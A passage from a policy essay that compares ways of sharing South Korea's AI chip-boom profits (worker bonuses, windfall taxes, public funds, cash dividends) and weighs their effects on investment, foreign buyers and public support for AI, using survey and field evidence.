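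Shareholders bear the loss first, and the state takes on part of it later. PwC says a large company can carry a loss forward for 15 years but can use it to offset no more than 80 percent of a later year's taxable income. If the chipmaker lost 10 trillion won one year and earned 10 trillion the next, it could deduct only 8 trillion and would owe 0.55 trillion in tax, despite making no net profit over the two years. It could deduct the other 2 trillion later.

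The budget loses nearly 29 trillion won between the first year and the third, and bonuses make income tax revenue less stable too. Park contrasts the swings in corporate tax with income tax, which has grown fairly steadily from the 40 trillion won range in 2012 to a forecast 180 trillion in 2027. The actual 2026 bonuses at Samsung and SK hynix could exceed 50 trillion won, which at Lim's rate would produce about 20 trillion in income tax, a ninth of the 2027 forecast. That revenue would disappear in a slump, along with the corporate tax.

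Only the fund still pays out in the loss year, though it would pay less if it held chip shares. If the government had come to rely on 28.8 trillion won a year in chip taxes, using the fund to replace that revenue would empty it in a single loss year and end the yearly payments.

One-time payments would give a family of four 2.2 million won from the first year's taxes, 1.1 million from the second year's and nothing from the third. The family would be worse off than before the boom only if it had taken on rent or debt expecting the payments to continue.

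### How fast the money arrives

South Korean employers must hand over the income tax they withhold by the tenth day of the following month, according to The Legal 500's tax guide *South Korea*. Tax on a bonus paid in February is therefore due by 10 March, a few weeks before the company settles its corporate tax on the profit that funded the bonus.

The 2026 figures show the same lag. Jun reports that income tax revenue from January to July rose 12.2 trillion won from a year earlier, while corporate tax revenue rose only 4.4 trillion won, even though chip profits had multiplied. Financial News (2026) attributes the rise in income tax through April to larger bonuses and more property sales, so chips explain only part of it. A new windfall tax would take longer to raise revenue than either existing tax, because parliament would have to pass it first.

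### The effect on the next plant

In the boom year, the company has 47.3 trillion won left after paying both the bonus and the windfall tax, enough to build four of the hypothetical 10 trillion won memory plants. A shortage of cash is therefore unlikely to hold back investment. Investment depends more on how much of the next plant's profit the owners expect to keep.

Suppose a new project has an equal chance of earning 30 trillion won above its cost or losing 20 trillion, both in today's money. Before any tax or bonus, the investor expects to gain 5 trillion. Corporate tax with full relief for losses reduces this to 3.6 trillion. Adding a 10 percent bonus reduces it to 2.5 trillion, while adding a 20 percent windfall tax without loss relief instead of the bonus reduces it to 0.6 trillion. The investor would go ahead in either case. With both the bonus and the windfall tax, the investor expects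 to lose 0.2 trillion and drops the project.

A government and a union that set their claims separately could therefore stop a project that neither meant to stop. If the windfall tax also refunded its share of losses, the expected gain would be 1.8 trillion won with all the claims in place, and the project would go ahead.

| | Reach | Speed | Durability | Incentive to invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
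| Profit-sharing bonus | 35,000 staff, about 170 million won each after tax | Early in the year after the profit | Shrinks with profit and stops in a loss year | A little weaker, because staff share gains but not losses |
| Windfall tax at 20 percent | Whoever benefits from 18 trillion won of public spending | Needs a new law, then a tax return | Ends with the boom | Much weaker without relief for losses |
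| Public fund | Present and future residents, about 22,000 won a year each | 25 years to match the cash payment | Lasts if the state spends only the earnings and the fund avoids chip shares | Depends on the tax that fills it |
| One-time cash payment | 51.7 million residents, about 557,000 won each | Months after the tax arrives (Taiwan took four from the vote) | Paid once | Depends on the tax, which voters may want to raise |

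The estimates of how far the fund and the cash payment would reach assume 28.8 trillion won of revenue. With the windfall tax, the cash payment would rise to about 905,000 won and the yearly payment to 36,000 won, though the same money could not fund both.

### Buyers and workers in other countries

The 100 trillion won comes largely from abroad, because Korean memory makers sell mainly to foreign cloud companies and to makers of phones and computers. It is about $75 billion, or roughly $9 for every person outside South Korea if the buyers passed on the whole cost. The buyers probably won't pass on all of it. Some will reduce cloud companies' profits, and some will fall on people who pay more for a phone and may never use the AI services that made memory scarce.

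If foreign shareholders own half the company, as they roughly have at Samsung and SK hynix in recent years, their half of what remains after the bonus and corporate tax is worth 32.6 trillion won. That is more than South Korea collects in tax and more than five times what the staff take home. They would also bear half of an 18 trillion won windfall tax, so South Korea would get 9 trillion won from foreigners, who have no vote there. That makes the tax politically attractive even if it discourages some investment.

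No government shares its chip taxes with the buyers' countries. The closest plan is Amount A, an older proposal from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. It would let the countries where a very large company's customers live tax a quarter of its profit above 10 percent of revenue. At the 80 percent margin that SK hynix earned in the third quarter of 2026, a profit of 100 trillion won comes from revenue of 125 trillion. The profit above the 10 percent threshold is 87.5 trillion, and a quarter of that is 21.9 trillion. South Korea would give up about 6 trillion won of tax, or 116,000 won for each resident, before various adjustments. The convention that would enact Amount A has never taken effect. It needs American support, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the wider OECD tax deal had no force in the United States.

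Governments have gone further in setting a minimum rate. Under the global minimum tax, PwC explains, large multinationals owe at least 15 percent in each country, and if one country charges less, others can collect the difference. Since January 2026, South Korea has itself collected any shortfall on profits earned there. The rule limits how far countries can undercut one another, but countries that buy memory from a company paying 27.5 percent would receive nothing from it. At the United Nations, governments began negotiating a new tax convention in 2025 and aim to finish in 2027. One of its first protocols concerns services sold across borders, so it would leave out chips, which are goods.

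Korean officials have raised the question in general terms. At a press conference in June 2026, President Lee said the sharing of excess corporate gains was likely to become "a global agenda item", Jung reports. His labour minister made a similar appeal to the International Labour Organization. Neither statement included a way to move money between countries.

Workers at packaging plants abroad would gain little even if their own countries passed profit-sharing laws. Multinationals often pay a foreign subsidiary its costs plus a small margin, and tax authorities generally accept this if an independent contractor would have charged the same. A plant that cost 1 trillion won a year to run and received an 8 percent margin on its costs would report a profit of 80 billion won whether memory sold at 25,000 or 75,000 won a module. If its 5,000 workers won 10 percent of that, each would get 1.6 million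 won.

A share of the parent company's pool would be worth far more to the packaging workers. One percent of the 10 trillion won is 100 billion won, or 20 million won for each of the 5,000, and it would reduce each Korean worker's 286 million won bonus by 2.9 million won. But the packaging workers can't vote on the Korean agreement, and their strike would hurt the company less if it could send the chips to another plant.

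## How each mechanism affects public support for AI

President Lai called Taiwan's payment an "AI dividend". Asia Business Daily reports that Kim Yong-beom, who proposed South Korea's national dividend, wanted a new social contract to spread the gains from AI beyond a few companies and asset owners. Both men seem to expect people to accept the boom more readily if they share in it. But people may not notice a small payment or connect it with AI, and they may resent that others received far more.

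### Small groups with large gains

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including those who did not take part, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is stronger in a large group, where one person's effort makes hardly any difference and absences go unnoticed.

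Suppose governments agree to limit the growth of AI data centres, and the profit of the hypothetical chipmaker with 35,000 staff falls from 100 trillion to 90 trillion won. Each worker loses 29 million won of bonus, or about 16 million after tax. The state loses about 2.9 trillion won in tax, or 56,000 won per resident if it had planned to pay the money out in cash. Residents together lose about five times as much as the staff do after tax. But even if one day of campaigning against the limit decided the outcome, a resident who gave up a day's pay of 200,000 won to campaign would lose more than they saved, while a chip worker would save eighty times that pay.

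| How the state or firm shares the money | Who loses if profit falls by a tenth | Loss per person | Who could organise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent bonus | 35,000 staff | 16 million won after tax | Their unions |
| Cash payment from this year's tax | 51.7 million residents | 56,000 won, once | Political parties |
| Fund that saves this year's tax and pays out the earnings | 51.7 million residents | 2,200 won a year | Political parties |
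| Public services | People who use or provide them | Depends on what the state cuts | Public-sector unions, contractors, local politicians |

The chip workers also have unions with officers, dues and membership lists, so they have already solved much of Olson's collective action problem. By his reasoning, the bonus agreements create an effective lobby for the AI boom, while the cash payments create almost none.

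### Benefits that create their own defenders

Large groups sometimes organise around a benefit. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) shows how Social Security, the American state pension, helped turn older people from one of the least politically active age groups into the most active. The pension gave them a reason to follow politics, and the income and free time to take part. It was also large, regular and easy to trace to the government. Benefits hidden in the tax system don't have this effect. Suzanne Mettler's *The Submerged State* (2011) found that 60 percent of Americans who had claimed the mortgage interest tax deduction said they had never used a government social programme.

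Alaska's dividend is easy to see because it arrives each year as a separate payment. In a 2017 telephone survey for the Economic Security Project, an American group that promotes cash payments, Alaskan voters preferred a new income tax to losing the dividend by roughly two to one. Most people dislike new taxes, so this is strong support, but legislators have still cut the payment.

Support for the dividend need not mean support for oil. Alaskans voted to keep a tax cut for oil companies in 2014 and rejected higher taxes on the largest fields in 2020 by about 58 percent to 42. The dividend is a poor explanation for those votes because it hardly depends on the current year's oil revenue. Likelier explanations are that many Alaskans work in the industry or for its suppliers, and that oil companies spent heavily on both campaigns. A dividend of this kind seems to make people support the dividend,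 and they may not care much whether the money came from oil or from shares in Nvidia.

### Do people watch windfall money less closely?

A payment might also change how people judge the government that hands it out. Many political scientists believe that citizens watch government spending more closely when the money comes from their taxes than when it comes from oil or aid. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested this with 1,863 randomly chosen adults in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas, shortly before an election for district head.

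Canvassers visited people at home as part of a public awareness campaign. One group paid a simulated tax to the district and learned what share of the district's revenue came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and learned what share came from windfalls. Separately, half the participants received real information about how the district spent its budget, while the rest received unrelated information. Paler then surveyed everyone and gave them postcards to send in, to see whether they would take a small action as well as answer questions.

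People in the tax group were about five percentage points more willing to monitor the budget and felt more strongly that it belonged to them. They were no more likely to send in a postcard, but they were about six points more likely to use the postcard to express dissatisfaction with the district head.

The spending information had a much bigger effect on opinion. It raised by about 44 points the share of people who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed. People in the windfall group cared as much about misused money as those in the tax group. Another team later re-ran the analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a register of replications.

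The extra money from Korea's chip boom is legally tax revenue, but two companies pay most of it, so ordinary households probably see it more like Blora's oil revenue than like their own income tax. Based on Paler's results, Koreans may watch the Future Fund a little less closely than they would a fund filled from their payslips. Publishing what the fund spends could make up for this, since people in Blora who saw the accounts objected to waste wherever the money came from.

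Telling people that the windfall is theirs may not be enough to make them feel that it is. In a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, Alvarado et al. (2024) kept the size of the budget the same but varied whether the money was described as coming from local taxes or mining, and how far it was described as belonging to the respondents. People's sense of ownership was easier to change for taxes than for windfalls. In South Korea, the governing party's chairman, Kim Min-seok, made this kind of appeal on 3 December 2026, when he defended the proposed dividend by pointing to the state's role in the chip boom and the public's contribution to it. The opposition leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, called the idea populism.

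### The test with carbon taxes

Economists have long suggested returning carbon tax revenue to the public in equal payments to make the taxes popular. In surveys about hypothetical policies, this usually raises support. Canada and Switzerland have tried it, and Mildenberger et al. (2022) studied both countries.

Canada's federal government introduced a carbon tax of Can$20 a tonne in April 2019 in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own. It returned the money to households through a credit on one adult's income tax return, and about 80 percent of households received more than they paid. The researchers surveyed the same people five times between February 2019, before the tax began, and May 2020. They started with 3,313 people in five provinces, and 899 completed every round.

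Support for carbon pricing changed little in the two rebate provinces in the study. It ended within two percentage points of where it began in Ontario and rose by five points to 32 percent in Saskatchewan. Party mattered far more than the rebate. In the last round, 75 percent of Liberal supporters in Ontario and 81 percent in Saskatchewan were in favour, compared with 32 and 13 percent of Conservatives, although rebates did not depend on how people voted.

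Many people did not know they had been paid. Just after the rebates went out, 55 percent of respondents in Ontario and 75 percent in Saskatchewan correctly believed they had received one. In British Columbia, which had no federal rebate, 13 percent thought they had. Recipients also underestimated the amount.

| | Average guess | Average rebate | Believed they had received one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Can$149 | Can$217 | 55 percent |
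| Saskatchewan | Can$268 | Can$444 | 75 percent |

Switzerland has paid rebates for longer, and people there knew even less about them. The Swiss get theirs as a health insurance discount, worth 5.35 francs a month in 2019. After more than ten years, 85 percent of respondents did not know about the discount, and only 12 percent knew that most of the tax revenue went back to the public.

In Canada, the researchers showed half of 605 respondents in the two rebate provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate marked. These people raised their estimates of the rebate but supported the tax no more than the others did, which suggests that ignorance of the rebate was not the whole problem. They also became more likely to believe that the rebate fell short of what the tax cost them, which was untrue for most households. This change was concentrated among Conservatives. Seeing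 the figure may have prompted people to compare it with a guess at their fuel costs, and those who already disliked the tax may have guessed high.

In Switzerland the researchers asked half of their 1,050 respondents to leave the computer and find their insurance form, then showed them all a sample form with the discount highlighted. Support for the existing tax rose modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Support for a higher tax did not change, even when the increase was only 0.03 francs on a litre of heating oil. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate.

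These experiments tested information about a rebate, not the rebate itself, and the Canadian surveys covered little more than a year. Canada later made the payments easier to see by depositing them directly into bank accounts every three months from July 2022. By 2024 a family of four in Ontario was getting Can$1,120 a year, but the tax had risen too, and the Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax". Mark Carney, a Liberal, cancelled the consumer tax and ended the payments as soon as he became prime minister in March 2025, even though the policy had left millions of Canadians better off.

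### From carbon rebates to chip money

Taiwan's payments are much harder to overlook than the Swiss discount, because NT$10,000 is worth about five years of that discount and arrives all at once. A true dividend could be easy to overlook. In the invented example, a savings fund would pay each resident 22,000 won a year (about $17), roughly a quarter of the Swiss discount. If a government paid this as a reduction in health insurance premiums, most people would probably never notice.

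People can also know about a payment without knowing where it came from. Taiwan's AI dividend comes from general revenue, but the label may still influence people because politicians and the press repeat it. 三立新聞網's *賴清德推AI紅利 全民共享普發1萬！「這國家」5月即拋類似分紅藍圖* describes the payment as returning the results of everybody's hard work and compares it with the Korean proposal. But a recipient could reasonably credit the whole economy or the government without thinking of AI.

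The biggest difference from carbon taxes is that households pay nothing when Samsung's tax bill rises. Drivers pay a carbon tax whenever they fill the tank, so they can weigh that cost against the rebate. A Korean who learns the exact size of the K-Bonus has no such cost to weigh, so the backlash that the researchers saw in Canada is less likely.

Koreans may, however, compare the proposed payment of 150,000 won with a memory worker's bonus of 600 million won, which is 4,000 times as large. Two of the mechanisms would then work against each other, because news of the bonus would make the payment look like an insult. People may also compare the payment with a more expensive phone, a higher electricity bill or a job they fear losing to AI.

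Party loyalty will probably affect support for these payments too. The governing party proposed the K-Bonus and the main opposition party attacked it, so many Koreans will judge it by who proposed it. Taiwan's parties both support a payment but disagree about its size and who has the right to set it. Their shared support may protect the payment from the kind of campaign that ended Canada's rebate, but it also makes it hard for either party to claim credit.

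### Support for AI, for chipmakers and for the government

A person can want Samsung to prosper, fear AI and vote against the government that sends them money. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reports that Korean unions were demanding both large profit-sharing bonuses and protection for their members' jobs against AI. Their members wanted more of the money from AI and less AI in their own workplaces, and these aims are compatible.

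South Koreans were already relatively unconcerned about AI before the sharing began. In the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), 16 percent of South Koreans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the lowest share among 25 countries, compared with 50 percent in the United States. Pew carried out the survey in the first half of 2025, months before SK hynix removed its bonus cap and a year before anyone proposed a national dividend, so neither can explain the result. A similar result in 2027 would not show that the payments had increased support for AI.

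Chip profits also don't explain the wider gap between Asia and the West. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of people in China and 80 percent in Indonesia thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Indonesia makes few of the chips behind the boom. The United States is home to Nvidia and most of the leading AI companies, and about six in ten American adults own shares, directly or through retirement accounts. Owning shares has not made Americans enthusiastic about AI, though the holdings are very unequal and so are a poor substitute for an equal dividend. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

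Before Samsung settled, most South Koreans polled disapproved of its union's demand for bonuses worth 15 percent of operating profit. In a Realmeter poll conducted on 29 April 2026 for the newspaper Energy Economy, 69.3 percent of respondents thought the demand and the planned strike were inappropriate, while 18.5 percent thought they were appropriate (Jo, 2026, *Seven in 10 people say Samsung Electronics labor union strike is inappropriate*). Disapproval was highest among people in their 60s, at 81 percent, but it was above 62 percent even among those under 40. It reached 80.7 percent in the south-west, the governing party's stronghold, so it was not simply a conservative reaction to a union.

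The wording probably increased the majority against the plans. The two answers were that the plans were inappropriate because they were excessive and might harm the industry's competitiveness, or that they were appropriate as a legitimate exercise of rights. The question also combined the bonus and the strike, so people who liked the bonus but feared the strike had to give one answer for both. In a follow-up question, Realmeter asked what would worry people most if production stopped. A third chose lost confidence in the Korean chip industry, 26 percent chose the harm to suppliers and the domestic economy, and 18 percent chose falling behind rivals such as TSMC.

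All three worries are about the health of the industry, so the poll is better evidence of support for Korean chipmakers than of resentment towards them. It suggests that the public was defending the chip industry against the workers who stood to gain most from it. The published questions did not mention AI, so the poll is not evidence of public attitudes towards it.

Payments can increase support for a government under the right conditions. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito (2011), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, studied a monthly payment that Uruguay made to poor households for about two and a half years. Officials used a score to decide who qualified, which let the researchers compare households just above and just below the cut-off. Those who received the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous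 one.

Uruguay's monthly payments were large for the families who received them, and their neighbours did not get them. A single payment to everyone has none of these advantages. Taiwan's governing party paid everyone NT$6,000 in 2023 and lost its legislative majority the following January. The opposition offered twice as much as the government and still had a disappointing election in November 2026. Neither result isolates the effect of the money, but neither suggests that such payments win elections.

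The carbon researchers measured support for a tax, Paler measured willingness to monitor a government, and Realmeter asked about a strike, but none of them tested whether a share of AI profits changes what a person thinks of AI. A direct test would need to promise or pay money to randomly chosen people, tell them it came from AI, and then ask them separately about AI, the chipmakers and the government. It would also need to compare this payment with an equal one labelled differently, because receiving any money may make people more cheerful.

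### The donation from Samsung's chip workers

In July 2026, Samsung's chip-side union announced that workers would be able to donate part of their new bonus. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 노사, DS 특별성과급 연계 사회공헌 프로그램 추진*, reports that they could give 0.5 to 1 percent and that the company might match each donation. The union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, told members that its officers would take part in response to the public backlash and as a gesture to shareholders. 장 (2026), in *삼성전자 노조 '성과급의 최대 1%' 사회공헌 추진*, also reports that the plan took account of how the public saw the company's labour dispute.

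By October the minimum had fallen to 0.2 percent. 박 and 권 report that the company will deduct the donation, along with tax and insurance, before it turns the rest of the bonus into shares, and that the two sides had not yet chosen who would receive the money. Choi then promised 50 million won of his own, and five other officers promised 10 million each, according to *삼성전자 노조위원장, 조합비 의혹 사과…집행부와 1억원 기부 약정* (박, 2026). He was also apologising to members for the worry caused by unconfirmed allegations about reward points earned on the union's card spending. The timing may have made the gesture less convincing.

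A memory worker who expects 600 million won and gives 1 percent would donate 6 million, the same amount that each worker in the phone and appliance division received in shares. At the minimum rate, the donation would be 1.2 million. *삼성 반도체 성과급 '사회 환원' 추진···10년 최대 3조 가능성도* (고, 2026) gives a possible total of up to 3 trillion won over ten years. Reaching that total without the company's contribution would require every worker to give the full 1 percent every year and the pool to stay at around 30 trillion won for a decade. If a fifth of the staff gave 0.5 percent of the 2026 pool and Samsung matched it, the total would be about 63 billion won, or 1,200 won per resident.

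The scheme therefore shares very little of the windfall. It might do more for the union's image if it paid for something people could see and connect with the donors, such as apprenticeships at suppliers or a clinic near a plant. The carbon rebates show the risk of spreading the money thinly, since many Canadians overlooked sums a hundred times larger.

### Would people paid from AI profits resist limits on AI?

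Critics of profit sharing can argue that it could make AI harder to restrict. If governments decided that AI was advancing too fast to be safe and wanted to limit the computing power that companies use to train it, anyone whose income depended on chip sales would have a reason to object, whatever they thought of the danger. Staff with a financial stake in an AI company have already shown how much influence they can have. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were hoping to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. They may also have trusted Altman or feared for the company, and nobody can say how much the money mattered.

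Korean chip workers' bonuses give them a reason to oppose some limits on AI, but not all. Memory makers sell mainly to foreign cloud companies, so a law on how employers in Korea use AI would barely reduce a Samsung worker's bonus. She could support strict rules on AI at work, as many unions do, and still receive it. An international limit on data centres would reduce her bonus, and the Korean government could oppose such a limit on her behalf but could not decide the matter alone.

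The treasury has a larger interest in the boom than the workers do, because it expects about a fifth of its 2027 tax revenue to come from the two chipmakers. It would therefore have a reason to resist limits even if it never paid anyone a dividend. In the invented example, if profit fell by 10 trillion won, a 20 percent windfall tax would raise the state's share of the loss from 2.75 trillion to 4.75 trillion won. The tax would give ministers more reason to oppose a limit and shareholders less reason to lobby against one.

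Saving chip tax revenue in a fund weakens the conflict between public income and limits on AI. If the fund holds a wide range of foreign assets, a limit on AI reduces future deposits but doesn't remove the money already saved. The fund's shares would probably still lose value, because AI companies make up a large part of world markets, but a fund with plenty of bonds would lose less. Citizens who live partly on past savings have less to lose from a slower boom than those who expect a cheque from this year's profits. Workers on a ten-year profit share have the most to lose.

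Supporters of sharing can fairly reply that people already bear risks from AI without having agreed to them. Someone may lose work to AI, pay more for a phone or live with dangers that the industry's own leaders describe, and receive nothing. If that person accepts rapid development, it is presumably because nobody has offered a choice. A share of the gains makes the bargain fairer, and agreement to a fair bargain means more than resignation to an unfair one. Kim Yong-beom makes a similar argument for a social contract. The argument holds only if people keep their share when they vote for limits on AI, since otherwise they would be penalized for that vote.

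Payment can also reduce consent. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for a nuclear waste store. When asked whether they would accept it, 51 percent said yes. When the researchers added that the Swiss parliament had decided to pay every resident thousands of francs a year, the share fell to 25 percent. Raising the offer persuaded only one person who had refused. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) that the money had displaced residents' sense of civic duty, because accepting the store for payment no longer felt like doing something for the country.

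A government that offered cash as compensation for the dangers of AI could get the same reaction. Politicians in Taipei and Seoul have instead described their payments as a share in national success, which avoids any suggestion of a bribe. But they have not asked people to agree to anything in exchange, so accepting the money does not imply consent to faster or riskier AI development.
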